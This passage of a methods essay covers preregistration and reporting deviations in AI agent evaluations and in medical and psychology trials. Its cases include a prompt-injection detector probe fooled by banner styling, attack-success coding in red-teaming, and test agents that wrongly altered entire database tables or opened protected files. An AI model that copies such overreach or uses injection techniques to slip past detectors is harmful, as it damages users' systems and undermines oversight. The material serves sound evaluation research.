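| An agent briefly held more extracted data than it needed, then repeated the step with a limit | One run without the verifier |
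| Both prompts gained an identical safety sentence | Runs 12 to 20 |
| A leftover file caused an entry to be written to the wrong run, and the agent's records were then corrected | One run |
| A suspected outside network connection turned out not to have happened | One run |

The masking fault shows a drawback of freezing software. Moutesidis found the fault before run 4 but left it in place because the plan locked the software version, then cleaned the files after the study.

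The prompt change matters most for the results. In two runs, one in each group, an agent trying to alter a single database record altered every row in the table. After run 11, Moutesidis added a sentence to the prompt forbidding such changes. Keeping the old prompt would have followed the plan but risked repeating the error, though only inside a disposable test system.

Both groups received the sentence at the same point, and the order of runs was random, so the change is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. It could still have altered the size of that difference. As a check, Moutesidis compared the number of removed findings before and after the change. The median rose from 2 to 5 with the verifier and stayed at 0 without it.

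The effect stayed in the same direction, but the check is too small to show whether the prompt altered it. The ten runs that used the verifier removed 2, 2, 8, 2, 2, 1, 10, 1, 2 and 8 findings. If they ran in this order, the later median of five comes from the last four runs, though no run removed close to five findings. The check also covers only the first outcome. A similar split for the share of true findings would have been more useful, since that is the result in doubt.

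### A flaw counted twice

Moutesidis froze a list of 20 known flaws before the experiment to measure how many of them the agent found. One login flaw is listed twice, under different categories, and the agent found it in all 20 runs, so every run received two points for one discovery.

Removing the duplicate changes the medians from 5 of 20 (25%) and 4 of 20 (20%) to 4 of 19 (21.1%) and 3 of 19 (15.8%). The paper gives both sets of figures. By luck, every run loses the same point, so the ranking does not change and the p-value stays at 0.158. If the agent had found the login flaw more often in one group, the duplicate would have given that group an undeserved advantage, and the frozen list would have preserved it.

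A registered follow-up of 40 runs used the corrected count and separated the verifier model from the code that enforces its decisions. The verifier accounted for 29 removals, and the acceptance rules made none on their own. The study missed its registered standard for keeping true findings, which required 95% confidence that the full system kept at least 90% of them. The system kept 76 of 81 (93.8%), with a lower bound of 87.5%. To meet the standard under the same formula, it could have lost at most three. One of the five losses occurred because masking had hidden the quotation the verifier needed, but the study would have missed the standard even without that loss.

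The follow-up's registration also included an exact test, but it was too large to compute, so Moutesidis used a random sample of the possible arrangements instead.

### A detector that passed its registered check

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, examined a probe for detecting prompt injection in the material an agent reads. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen attacked step higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

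The probe's design and five pass marks were locked on 24 April 2026, before any probe was trained on real data. For attacks displayed as a banner on a web page, the probe scored 0.998 on the 20 browsing sessions kept for testing.

The plan included a check that the probe was not simply reacting to banners. Against clean pages, attacks scored 0.998 and harmless banners scored 0.537. The gap of 0.461 was well above the pass mark of 0.20, but the harmless banners also differed from the attacks in colour, length and style. After seeing the 0.998 result, Li and colleagues made new banners that matched the attacks in colour, font, size and position.

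| Matched banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of attacks against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe scored gibberish as highly as an attack, so the 0.998 is not evidence that it detects malicious instructions. The 0.718 is some evidence that it responds partly to meaning, but that figure depends on only five harmless texts. The unregistered analysis was more informative here than the registered one because the locked control was a weak test.

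The paper lists five deviations and additions. Two are analyses added after the main result: the matched banners and a comparison with simple measures such as prompt length. The third raised the share of sessions containing an attack from the planned default of 25% to 100%. The other two are registered measurements that did not work. One depended on the agent producing valid actions, which it did only 0.5% of the time. The other was meant to show whether an attack changed the agent's next action, but the setup replaced the agent's history with a recorded one at every step, so the measured change was always zero.

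Li and colleagues also list the controls they tried after the main result, including one variant they dropped, so readers can see that the team did not pick the most damaging contrast from a long undisclosed search. The new controls used the same 20 test sessions, so the team calls its interpretation exploratory and says that confirming it would need fresh data or a further test.

### What a lock can do for a small study

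These experiments had 15 runs per condition at each boundary, 10 runs per group and 20 test sessions. Dhuri and Moutesidis each worked alone, and the probe study had three authors. Registration limits the choices that can sway results from such small samples, but it does not increase the sample size or give a researcher working alone a colleague to question those choices.

A minimum sample is one useful limit. *The Fly That Stopped*, also by Moutesidis, compared two ways for a security scanner to choose its next action. In the first confirmatory campaign, seven of nine pairs tied and the other two favoured the new method. The plan required at least five untied pairs, so there was no verdict. Five is a sensible minimum because it is the smallest number that can reach significance in this test. If the methods do not differ, the chance that all five pairs favour the new one is 1 in 32, or 3.1%.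 The next campaign had six untied pairs, all favouring the new method (p = 0.016), but it included only targets screened to use up the scanner's full allowance of steps. Dhuri's minimum of 20 did not match the verdict rules in this way, since one of the verdicts needed 35.

Blind coding can also protect a lone researcher from bias. The automatic checkers in Dhuri's study flagged 11 possible bugs with no file and 6 with the rules file, a difference that favoured the main hypothesis. Dhuri then read all 31 flags from the three conditions without knowing which condition each came from, and rejected every one as a false alarm.

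Working alone caused a problem in the same study. Dhuri had registered an early look at the results to decide whether to run a further condition that repeated the rules at each step. But Dhuri was also the only person available for blind coding, and the early look would have revealed results by condition. Dhuri skipped it, and the extra condition never ran, although the later analysis showed that two agents had met the trigger for running it. A second person could have done the early analysis and told Dhuri only whether to run the extra condition.

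Blind coding also did not correct an error in what the coder was shown. Dhuri at first reviewed only the final messages that a program had flagged for containing certain phrases. By that count, agents asked for confirmation before a destructive action in 7 of 45 runs. A wider search raised the number to 28, but by then Dhuri had opened the key showing which condition each run belonged to. None of the registered verdicts used these counts.

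A trial with a known answer could have revealed the more serious faults before the lock. Dhuri could have sent one deliberate forbidden request through the whole system under each condition and checked whether the count of crossings rose. The count would have stayed at zero in the conditions with no file or the rules file, which would have exposed the missing runs before the experiment instead of almost three weeks after it.

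## How deviations should be disclosed

Dhuri, Moutesidis, and Li et al. all listed their departures from their plans. Studies of medicine and psychology, which have enough registrations to check, show that most researchers leave some departures unreported.

### Undisclosed changes in medicine and psychology

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every clinical trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals endorsed CONSORT, which asks authors to report every outcome they specified in advance and explain any changes. A researcher listed the outcomes specified before each trial began, using the protocol or, if no early protocol was public, the registry entry. The researcher then searched the published report for each outcome. A second researcher checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it.

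| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with at least one discrepancy | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Planned secondary outcomes correctly reported | 450 of 818 (55%) |
| New outcomes that authors did not declare as new | 365 (5.4 per trial) |
| Share of new outcomes that authors did declare | 13.7% |

The team counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the change. The discrepancies are therefore undisclosed changes, and the trials may also have had many disclosed ones. One missing secondary outcome was enough for a trial to count toward the 87%, so the figure does not mean that most main results were unreliable.

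The study does not show whether the changes favoured the results the authors wanted. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of eight earlier studies on that question. In that review, switching outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half of the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and two journals published none. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but after an average of 150 days. Readers need the disclosure in the paper itself, because a later correction may never appear.

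Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, did a similar check in psychology. They collected all 23 articles, with 38 plans between them, that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. They set aside four plans because they could not tell which document was the final version, and seven more because a basic element such as the statistical analysis was missing.

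Two raters compared the other 27 studies with their plans on six points. Two studies had no deviations and one disclosed all of them. The other 24 (89%) left at least one undisclosed, and nine of those disclosed none. The three points with the most deviations were these:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | At least one undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
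| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

In a re-analysis of stored transcripts, the census would settle the first two and the analysis script the third.

These counts probably understate how much freedom the researchers had, because the raters recorded no deviation when a plan was vague but compatible with the article. A vague plan can therefore have fewer recorded deviations than a precise one. For example, one plan listed possible predictors for a regression without saying which the model would include, so the raters counted the more precise model in the article as following the plan.

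A later analysis of studies that record brain activity with EEG also found that few fully followed their plans. According to The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy*, Peter Clayson's team identified 385 registered studies, 92 of which had led to published papers. Only 15 of the 92 fully matched their registrations. The article does not report how many of the other 77 disclosed what they had changed.

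Most undisclosed deviations may be innocent. *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting deviations (Willroth and Atherton, 2024), summarises the reasons that authors gave Claesen's team. Some had followed a reviewer's suggestion, and some had made honest mistakes, such as a typo in the plan. Others thought the detail was not relevant enough to report, but readers cannot judge that if they do not know about the change.

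Authors may also worry that disclosure will count against them. Willroth and Atherton asked 34 editors of psychology journals how a deviation would affect their view of a paper, from 1 (very negatively) to 5 (very positively). The average was 3.3 if the authors had reported and explained the deviation, and 1.3 if it was discovered during peer review. The team had contacted 170 editors, and those who replied may care more about registration than the rest. Authors also face no penalty for an undisclosed deviation unless someone finds it, and these editors said they compared papers with their plans only about 65% of the time.

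### What to put in a disclosure row

Willroth and Atherton propose a table with one row per deviation. Authors quote the registered wording, describe what they did instead, and choose the type of change, the reason and the timing from lists. They then explain how the change affects the interpretation of the results. In the worked example, a team did not divide participants' ages by ten as planned, and explained in the table that this altered only the units of the results, not their direction or significance.

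The timing list has five stages:

1. before data collection
2. during data collection
3. after collection, but before the researchers had access to the data
4. after access, but before they knew the results of the planned analysis
5. after they knew those results

The first two stages cannot apply to a re-analysis, because the data already exist. The fourth is too broad because it covers both an analyst who has opened one transcript and a team that has coded all of them but not added up the totals. A row for a re-analysis therefore needs the date and a separate entry for what the team had seen by then.

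*When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) gives five reasons for departing from a plan. The examples below are hypothetical and use the test of models A and B.

| Reason | Example |
|---|---|
| Unforeseen event | The provider withdraws the language model that was going to code the transcripts |
| Error in the plan | The census lists the same run twice |
| Missing information | The codebook has no rule for partial success |
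| Violation of an untested assumption | The planned test treats runs as independent, but many are copies of one request |
| Failure of an auxiliary hypothesis, a background belief that the test relies on | The team assumed that the log records every tool call, but it omits blocked ones |

Even when there is a good reason for a change, there may be more than one way to make it. A duplicate in the census has only one sensible correction, but a missing rule for partial success can be filled in several ways, and an analyst who already knows the totals could choose the one that gives the result they prefer.

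Lakens asks authors to assess how each deviation affected the severity of the test and the validity of the conclusion. Lakens's textbook chapter *Preregistration and Transparency* defines a severe test as one that is likely to prove a prediction wrong if it is wrong and right if it is right, and a valid conclusion as one that is approximately true. For example, excluding participants who were too drunk to respond meaningfully would probably make a test more severe, even if the plan did not anticipate them. Other deviations make the conclusion more valid but the test less severe, which Lakens considers justifiable if the authors can argue for it convincingly.

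Authors usually cannot measure how much a deviation reduced a test's severity, because they do not know what changes they would have made if the data had been different. Readers therefore also need the result under the original rule, which Willroth and Atherton recommend reporting whenever possible.

Suppose the locked codebook for models A and B counted only completed attacks, and the analyst decided to include partial successes after seeing the totals. Model A's attack success rate would rise from 20% to 32%. The row could look like this, turned on its side to fit the page:

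| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registered text | Codebook v1: "A run is a success if the agent completes the forbidden task." All runs stay in the denominator. |
| What the team did | Also counted runs in which the agent started the forbidden task but did not finish it. This changed the codes of 30 runs, 24 against A and 6 against B (list attached). |
| When | 3 June, 12 days after the lock |
| What the team had seen | All 400 transcripts and both models' totals under v1 |
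| Why | In many of the partial runs, the agent had opened a protected file before it stopped. The team considers this harmful, but v1 treats it as a failed attack. |
| Result under the registered rule | A: 40/200 (20%). B: 50/200 (25%). |
| Result under the new rule | A: 64/200 (32%). B: 56/200 (28%). |
| Effect on conclusions | A now has the higher rate. The gap is not statistically significant under either rule. |

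The row includes B's results even though A's partial successes prompted the change. If it gave only A's figures, readers would see a rise of 12 percentage points but not that the order of the two models had reversed. The list of affected runs lets an outsider check the new codes by reading 30 transcripts instead of 400.

The registered result should remain the main one here. Willroth and Atherton advise keeping to the plan when a change is neither strictly necessary nor a clear improvement, and reporting the alternative as a supplement. The new rule may be better for some purposes, but the old one can also be used to answer a reasonable question. This advice would not suit a registered measure that cannot work, such as Dhuri's count of boundary crossings when a gate blocked them all. The paper should still report that count, but explain the fault beside it and draw no conclusions from the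 count.

### Clarification, amendment or deviation?

A wording change that alters any item's code is more than a clarification. It can be an amendment only if it is made before anyone analyses the affected data. Once analysis has begun, using the new rule deviates from the registered plan, even if the team announces the change.

The same change can be an amendment for one part of a study and a deviation for another. Suppose a team decides to count partial successes after its coders have finished model A's runs but before they have opened model B's. The change is an amendment for B's success rate, but a deviation for A's rate and for the comparison between the two, because the team already knew A's result.

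Some registries let researchers file a dated update to their plan. Willroth and Atherton consider this suitable for correcting accidental omissions before data collection or analysis begins. Once the results are known, they want changes to go in the table of deviations instead. Otherwise the latest version of the plan would match the paper, and only readers who opened the older versions would see that the plan had changed.

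Coding a small random sample under both wordings can miss the runs that a change affects. The new rule for partial success changes the codes for 30 of the 400 runs. A random sample of 20 would miss all 30 about 20% of the time, and a sample of 50 would miss them less than 2% of the time. Coders can do better by picking the runs they found hardest to classify, since a change of wording is most likely to affect those.

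Sometimes the plan does not cover a decision that the researchers have to make. Willroth and Atherton call such a decision an "unregistered step" and give these steps their own section in the table. In their example, a plan to study rural and urban residents did not specify whether rurality would be treated as a set of categories or a continuous scale. The first author ran the continuous analysis, then realised that the team had intended to use categories. The paper reports the categorical analysis as the main result and notes that the continuous analysis gave the same pattern.

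If model A's codebook had said only "attack success", counting partial successes would be an unregistered step. By the standard Claesen and colleagues used, it would probably not count as a deviation, but the paper should still report the results with and without partial successes.

### Putting the important deviations first

In a long list such as Dhuri's nineteen rows, readers can easily miss the one that matters. Authors can sort the rows by their effect on the conclusions:

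| Order | Effect of the deviation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | It changes a conclusion | Partial successes reverse the published ranking of A and B |
| Second | Nobody can tell, because there is no result under the registered rule | The registered script never ran |
| Third | It changes a number but no conclusion | A duplicate in the census moves a rate by half a point |
| Last | It changes no result | A typo in a variable's name |

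This order depends on what the authors conclude. If they conclude that B is more vulnerable than A, the new rule for partial success belongs at the top because it reverses the ranking. If they conclude only that the test found no significant difference, the same change belongs in the third group. A developer might instead refuse to release any model with an attack success rate above 25%. Model A would then pass under the registered rule and fail under the new one, even though the comparison with B is still inconclusive. The plan should list the conclusions the authors intend to draw, to prevent them from softening a conclusion until no deviation seems to affect it.

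Authors also need to check the combined effect of the deviations. Suppose the limit for release is one third. Counting partial successes raises A's rate to 32%, and excluding the crashed runs raises it to 22.2%, so A passes after either change alone. With both changes, the rate is 35.6% and A fails. If authors assessed each row of the table separately, they would put both changes in the third group and miss the only result that matters for release. The simplest safeguard is to report the main result once with every deviation reversed.

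Even low-ranked deviations should be disclosed. *Annals of Internal Medicine*, one of the journals in COMPare, suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results. A particular switch may meet that condition, but readers can check only if the authors disclose the switch.

### When the registered script cannot run

The second group includes a difficult case, in which researchers want to follow the plan but their software prevents it. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI agent takes over a task using an incorrect record of what has happened so far.

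In one experiment, researchers froze a task just after an agent had written to a database. They then independently varied whether the record showed success or failure and whether the database included the change. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there. When the change was missing, models completed 28% of tasks after a report of success and 45% after a report of failure. When the change was present, they completed 49% and 38%, respectively. The registered main result was the difference between the effects of the reported outcome in these two conditions, which was 27 percentage points.

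The team had locked a script to calculate this result, but the script never ran on the data. It could start only after a sealed replay of the runs. The replay needed a file that the original data-collection program was supposed to write at the end, but the team had collected the data with a separate program that could resume after interruptions. The original program had no record of those runs and would have tried to repeat them all, at further cost, so it never wrote the file.

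Pakhomov and colleagues wrote a new program from the registered specification rather than create the missing file by hand or relax the script's checks. The specification fixed the unit of analysis, the quantity to estimate, the method for calculating intervals and the random seed. The new program left out the requirement for the sealed replay. A second program, written from the same specification without using the first one's code, matched its results on all 16 comparisons and all 12 group averages.

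They also needed a substitute for the replay, which was meant to verify the data. They re-executed the recorded code of all 1,040 runs and got the same success or failure label every time. The final databases matched exactly in 1,037 runs. The other three differed only in a delivery time that the test environment sets at random.

This is a good substitute for the registered script because the specification left few choices open, the data were complete, and the file was missing for a reason unrelated to the results. The two programs worked much like two coders applying the same codebook, so their agreement suggests that the specification was clear and that neither program contained an unusual mistake.

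Agreement between the two programs would be weaker evidence if whoever wrote the second had seen the first one's results or shared its author's assumptions. The team used AI coding agents for some of the implementation, and two programs written with the same model could contain the same misreading. Someone outside the team who had not seen the results could write a more independent version. The team could also have run a copy of the locked script with only the replay requirement removed, and published the difference between the two files. This would also be a disclosed deviation, but closer to the registered analysis than a program written from scratch.

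Agreement between two programs is less reassuring for a follow-up experiment in the same paper, which tested whether a false claim of success steers a model towards particular parts of a task. The team planned 4,320 runs but obtained 4,068. A provider refused 45 of the missing runs outright, and the plan did not allow retries. The registered program did not accept incomplete data, so the team chose which runs to analyse after collection had stopped.

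Again, two new programs agreed, this time on all 50 comparisons. As Pakhomov and colleagues point out, such agreement protects against coding errors but not against choosing the data after seeing them. Applying the registered selection to the complete blocks of runs was a better check. It gave an effect of 4.627 percentage points, against 4.628 for the selection made afterwards. The lower ends of the two intervals were 2.990 and 2.989, just short of the registered margin of 3 points. The team called the result unresolved instead of rounding up.

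A rewritten program can replace a locked script if the remaining work is calculation from fixed data and a complete specification, but not if it involves judgement. For example, if a provider withdraws the model meant to code the transcripts, two other models might agree with each other and still differ from the planned one. The authors should then report the new model's results as a deviation. If the withdrawn model had already coded some transcripts, they could measure how often the new one gives the same codes.

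Running the script on simulated data beforehand, as the chapter by Lakens recommends, might not have revealed the missing-file problem, because the fault was in the connection between the collection program and the script. To catch it, the team would have had to collect a few trial runs with the program it planned to use, close the collection and then start the locked script.

### Reporting standards

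A reporting standard needs someone to check that authors follow it. The CONSORT guideline has been clear for years that authors may change a trial's outcomes if they declare the changes, and 585 journals had endorsed it by the time COMPare published its results. Goldacre and colleagues nevertheless found undisclosed changes in all five journals they checked, and some editors appeared not to understand that the guideline permits only declared changes.

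*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for AI evaluation, from setting goals to reviewing the results. Before collecting data, a team deposits its plan in a repository that records the date. At the end, the team adds a final report to the registration, documenting and explaining any deviations from the plan. The protocol covers many kinds of evaluation, and its worked examples include a red-teaming exercise, in which testers search for prompts that make a model fail.

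PREP-Eval also lets a team adjust its analysis plan while exploring the data, before the main analysis. This is sensible if the data are in an unexpected format, but it could also let a team choose its rule for partial success after seeing which model the rule favours. The plan is already registered by then, so the final report would have to explain such a change as a deviation. However, the protocol's outline does not require the result under the original plan, so a team could comply without telling readers that the change had reversed the order of A and B. Requiring that result would make the final report much more useful.

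Carro and colleagues do not specify a format for the explanation, but teams can borrow one from psychology. Willroth and Atherton provide a blank table, and the Leibniz Institute for Psychology's *PreReg* has an online form that exports the list of deviations as a PDF for deposit in an archive. A security team would need to add fields for the codebook version and for what the team had seen before deviating.

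AI developers have begun to publish their own advice. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design, run and report tests of whether a model causes or contributes to harm. Anthropic uses these tests to decide whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations.

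If a developer broadens its codebook's definition of a harmful answer between two releases, the new model's score reflects both its behaviour and the new definition. The developer can separate the two by rescoring the older model's stored answers under the new definition. It could then publish both models' results under both definitions, in a row like the one for model A.

### Light or strict requirements

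A light requirement might be a dated codebook and a table of deviations. A strict one would add checks by people outside the team, such as holding a copy of the plan before the run or comparing the plan with the finished paper. These checks provide stronger evidence but take more work, which can be hard to justify for a small study.

In COMPare, each trial took between one and seven hours to assess, partly because the researchers had to find the plan, match its outcomes to the paper and resolve differences in terminology. A trial's own researchers already know most of this and can record each change as they make it, so a table of deviations takes them little time and spares outside checkers much of this work.

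Heavy requirements can also discourage registration. Willroth and Atherton note that some researchers avoid it because they believe deviations are forbidden, or because they lack resources and clear guidance. If stricter rules led more researchers to skip registration, readers would have no plan to compare with the paper. Small teams are the most likely to struggle. Even Angulo and colleagues, with two outside coders, lacked the time and money to recode nine pilot documents.

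Strict checks can also fail for technical reasons. The sealed replay in Pakhomov and colleagues' study was meant to make the analysis more trustworthy, but it blocked the registered script. Nothing appears to have been wrong with the data, and a simpler lock might have let the team run its planned analysis.

The main argument for strict requirements is that voluntary disclosure has a poor record. The trials in COMPare appeared in journals that had publicly committed to good reporting, and the psychology articles had badges for preregistration. The authors' explanations suggest that carelessness was a common cause, which a simple table would help prevent. But researchers who hid a change to improve their results would be unlikely to admit it, and only an outside check can catch them or those who honestly misremember the plan.

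A study can adopt some strict checks without adopting all of them, because some take little time. Depositing a codebook with an outside timestamping service takes minutes, and publishing the list of runs takes little longer if it contains nothing sensitive. Hiring outsiders to code the transcripts again is far more expensive. An exploratory study could reasonably stop at the timestamp and the table. For a test that determines whether a company releases a model, or that ranks a competitor's product, an outsider should also compare the plan with the report before publication, because the consequences of a wrong decision outweigh the several hours this takes one person.

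Recording partial successes separately from the start further reduces the work of disclosure. Otherwise, someone has to reread all 290 runs coded as failures to find the 30 partial successes, which would take about 24 hours at five minutes per transcript.
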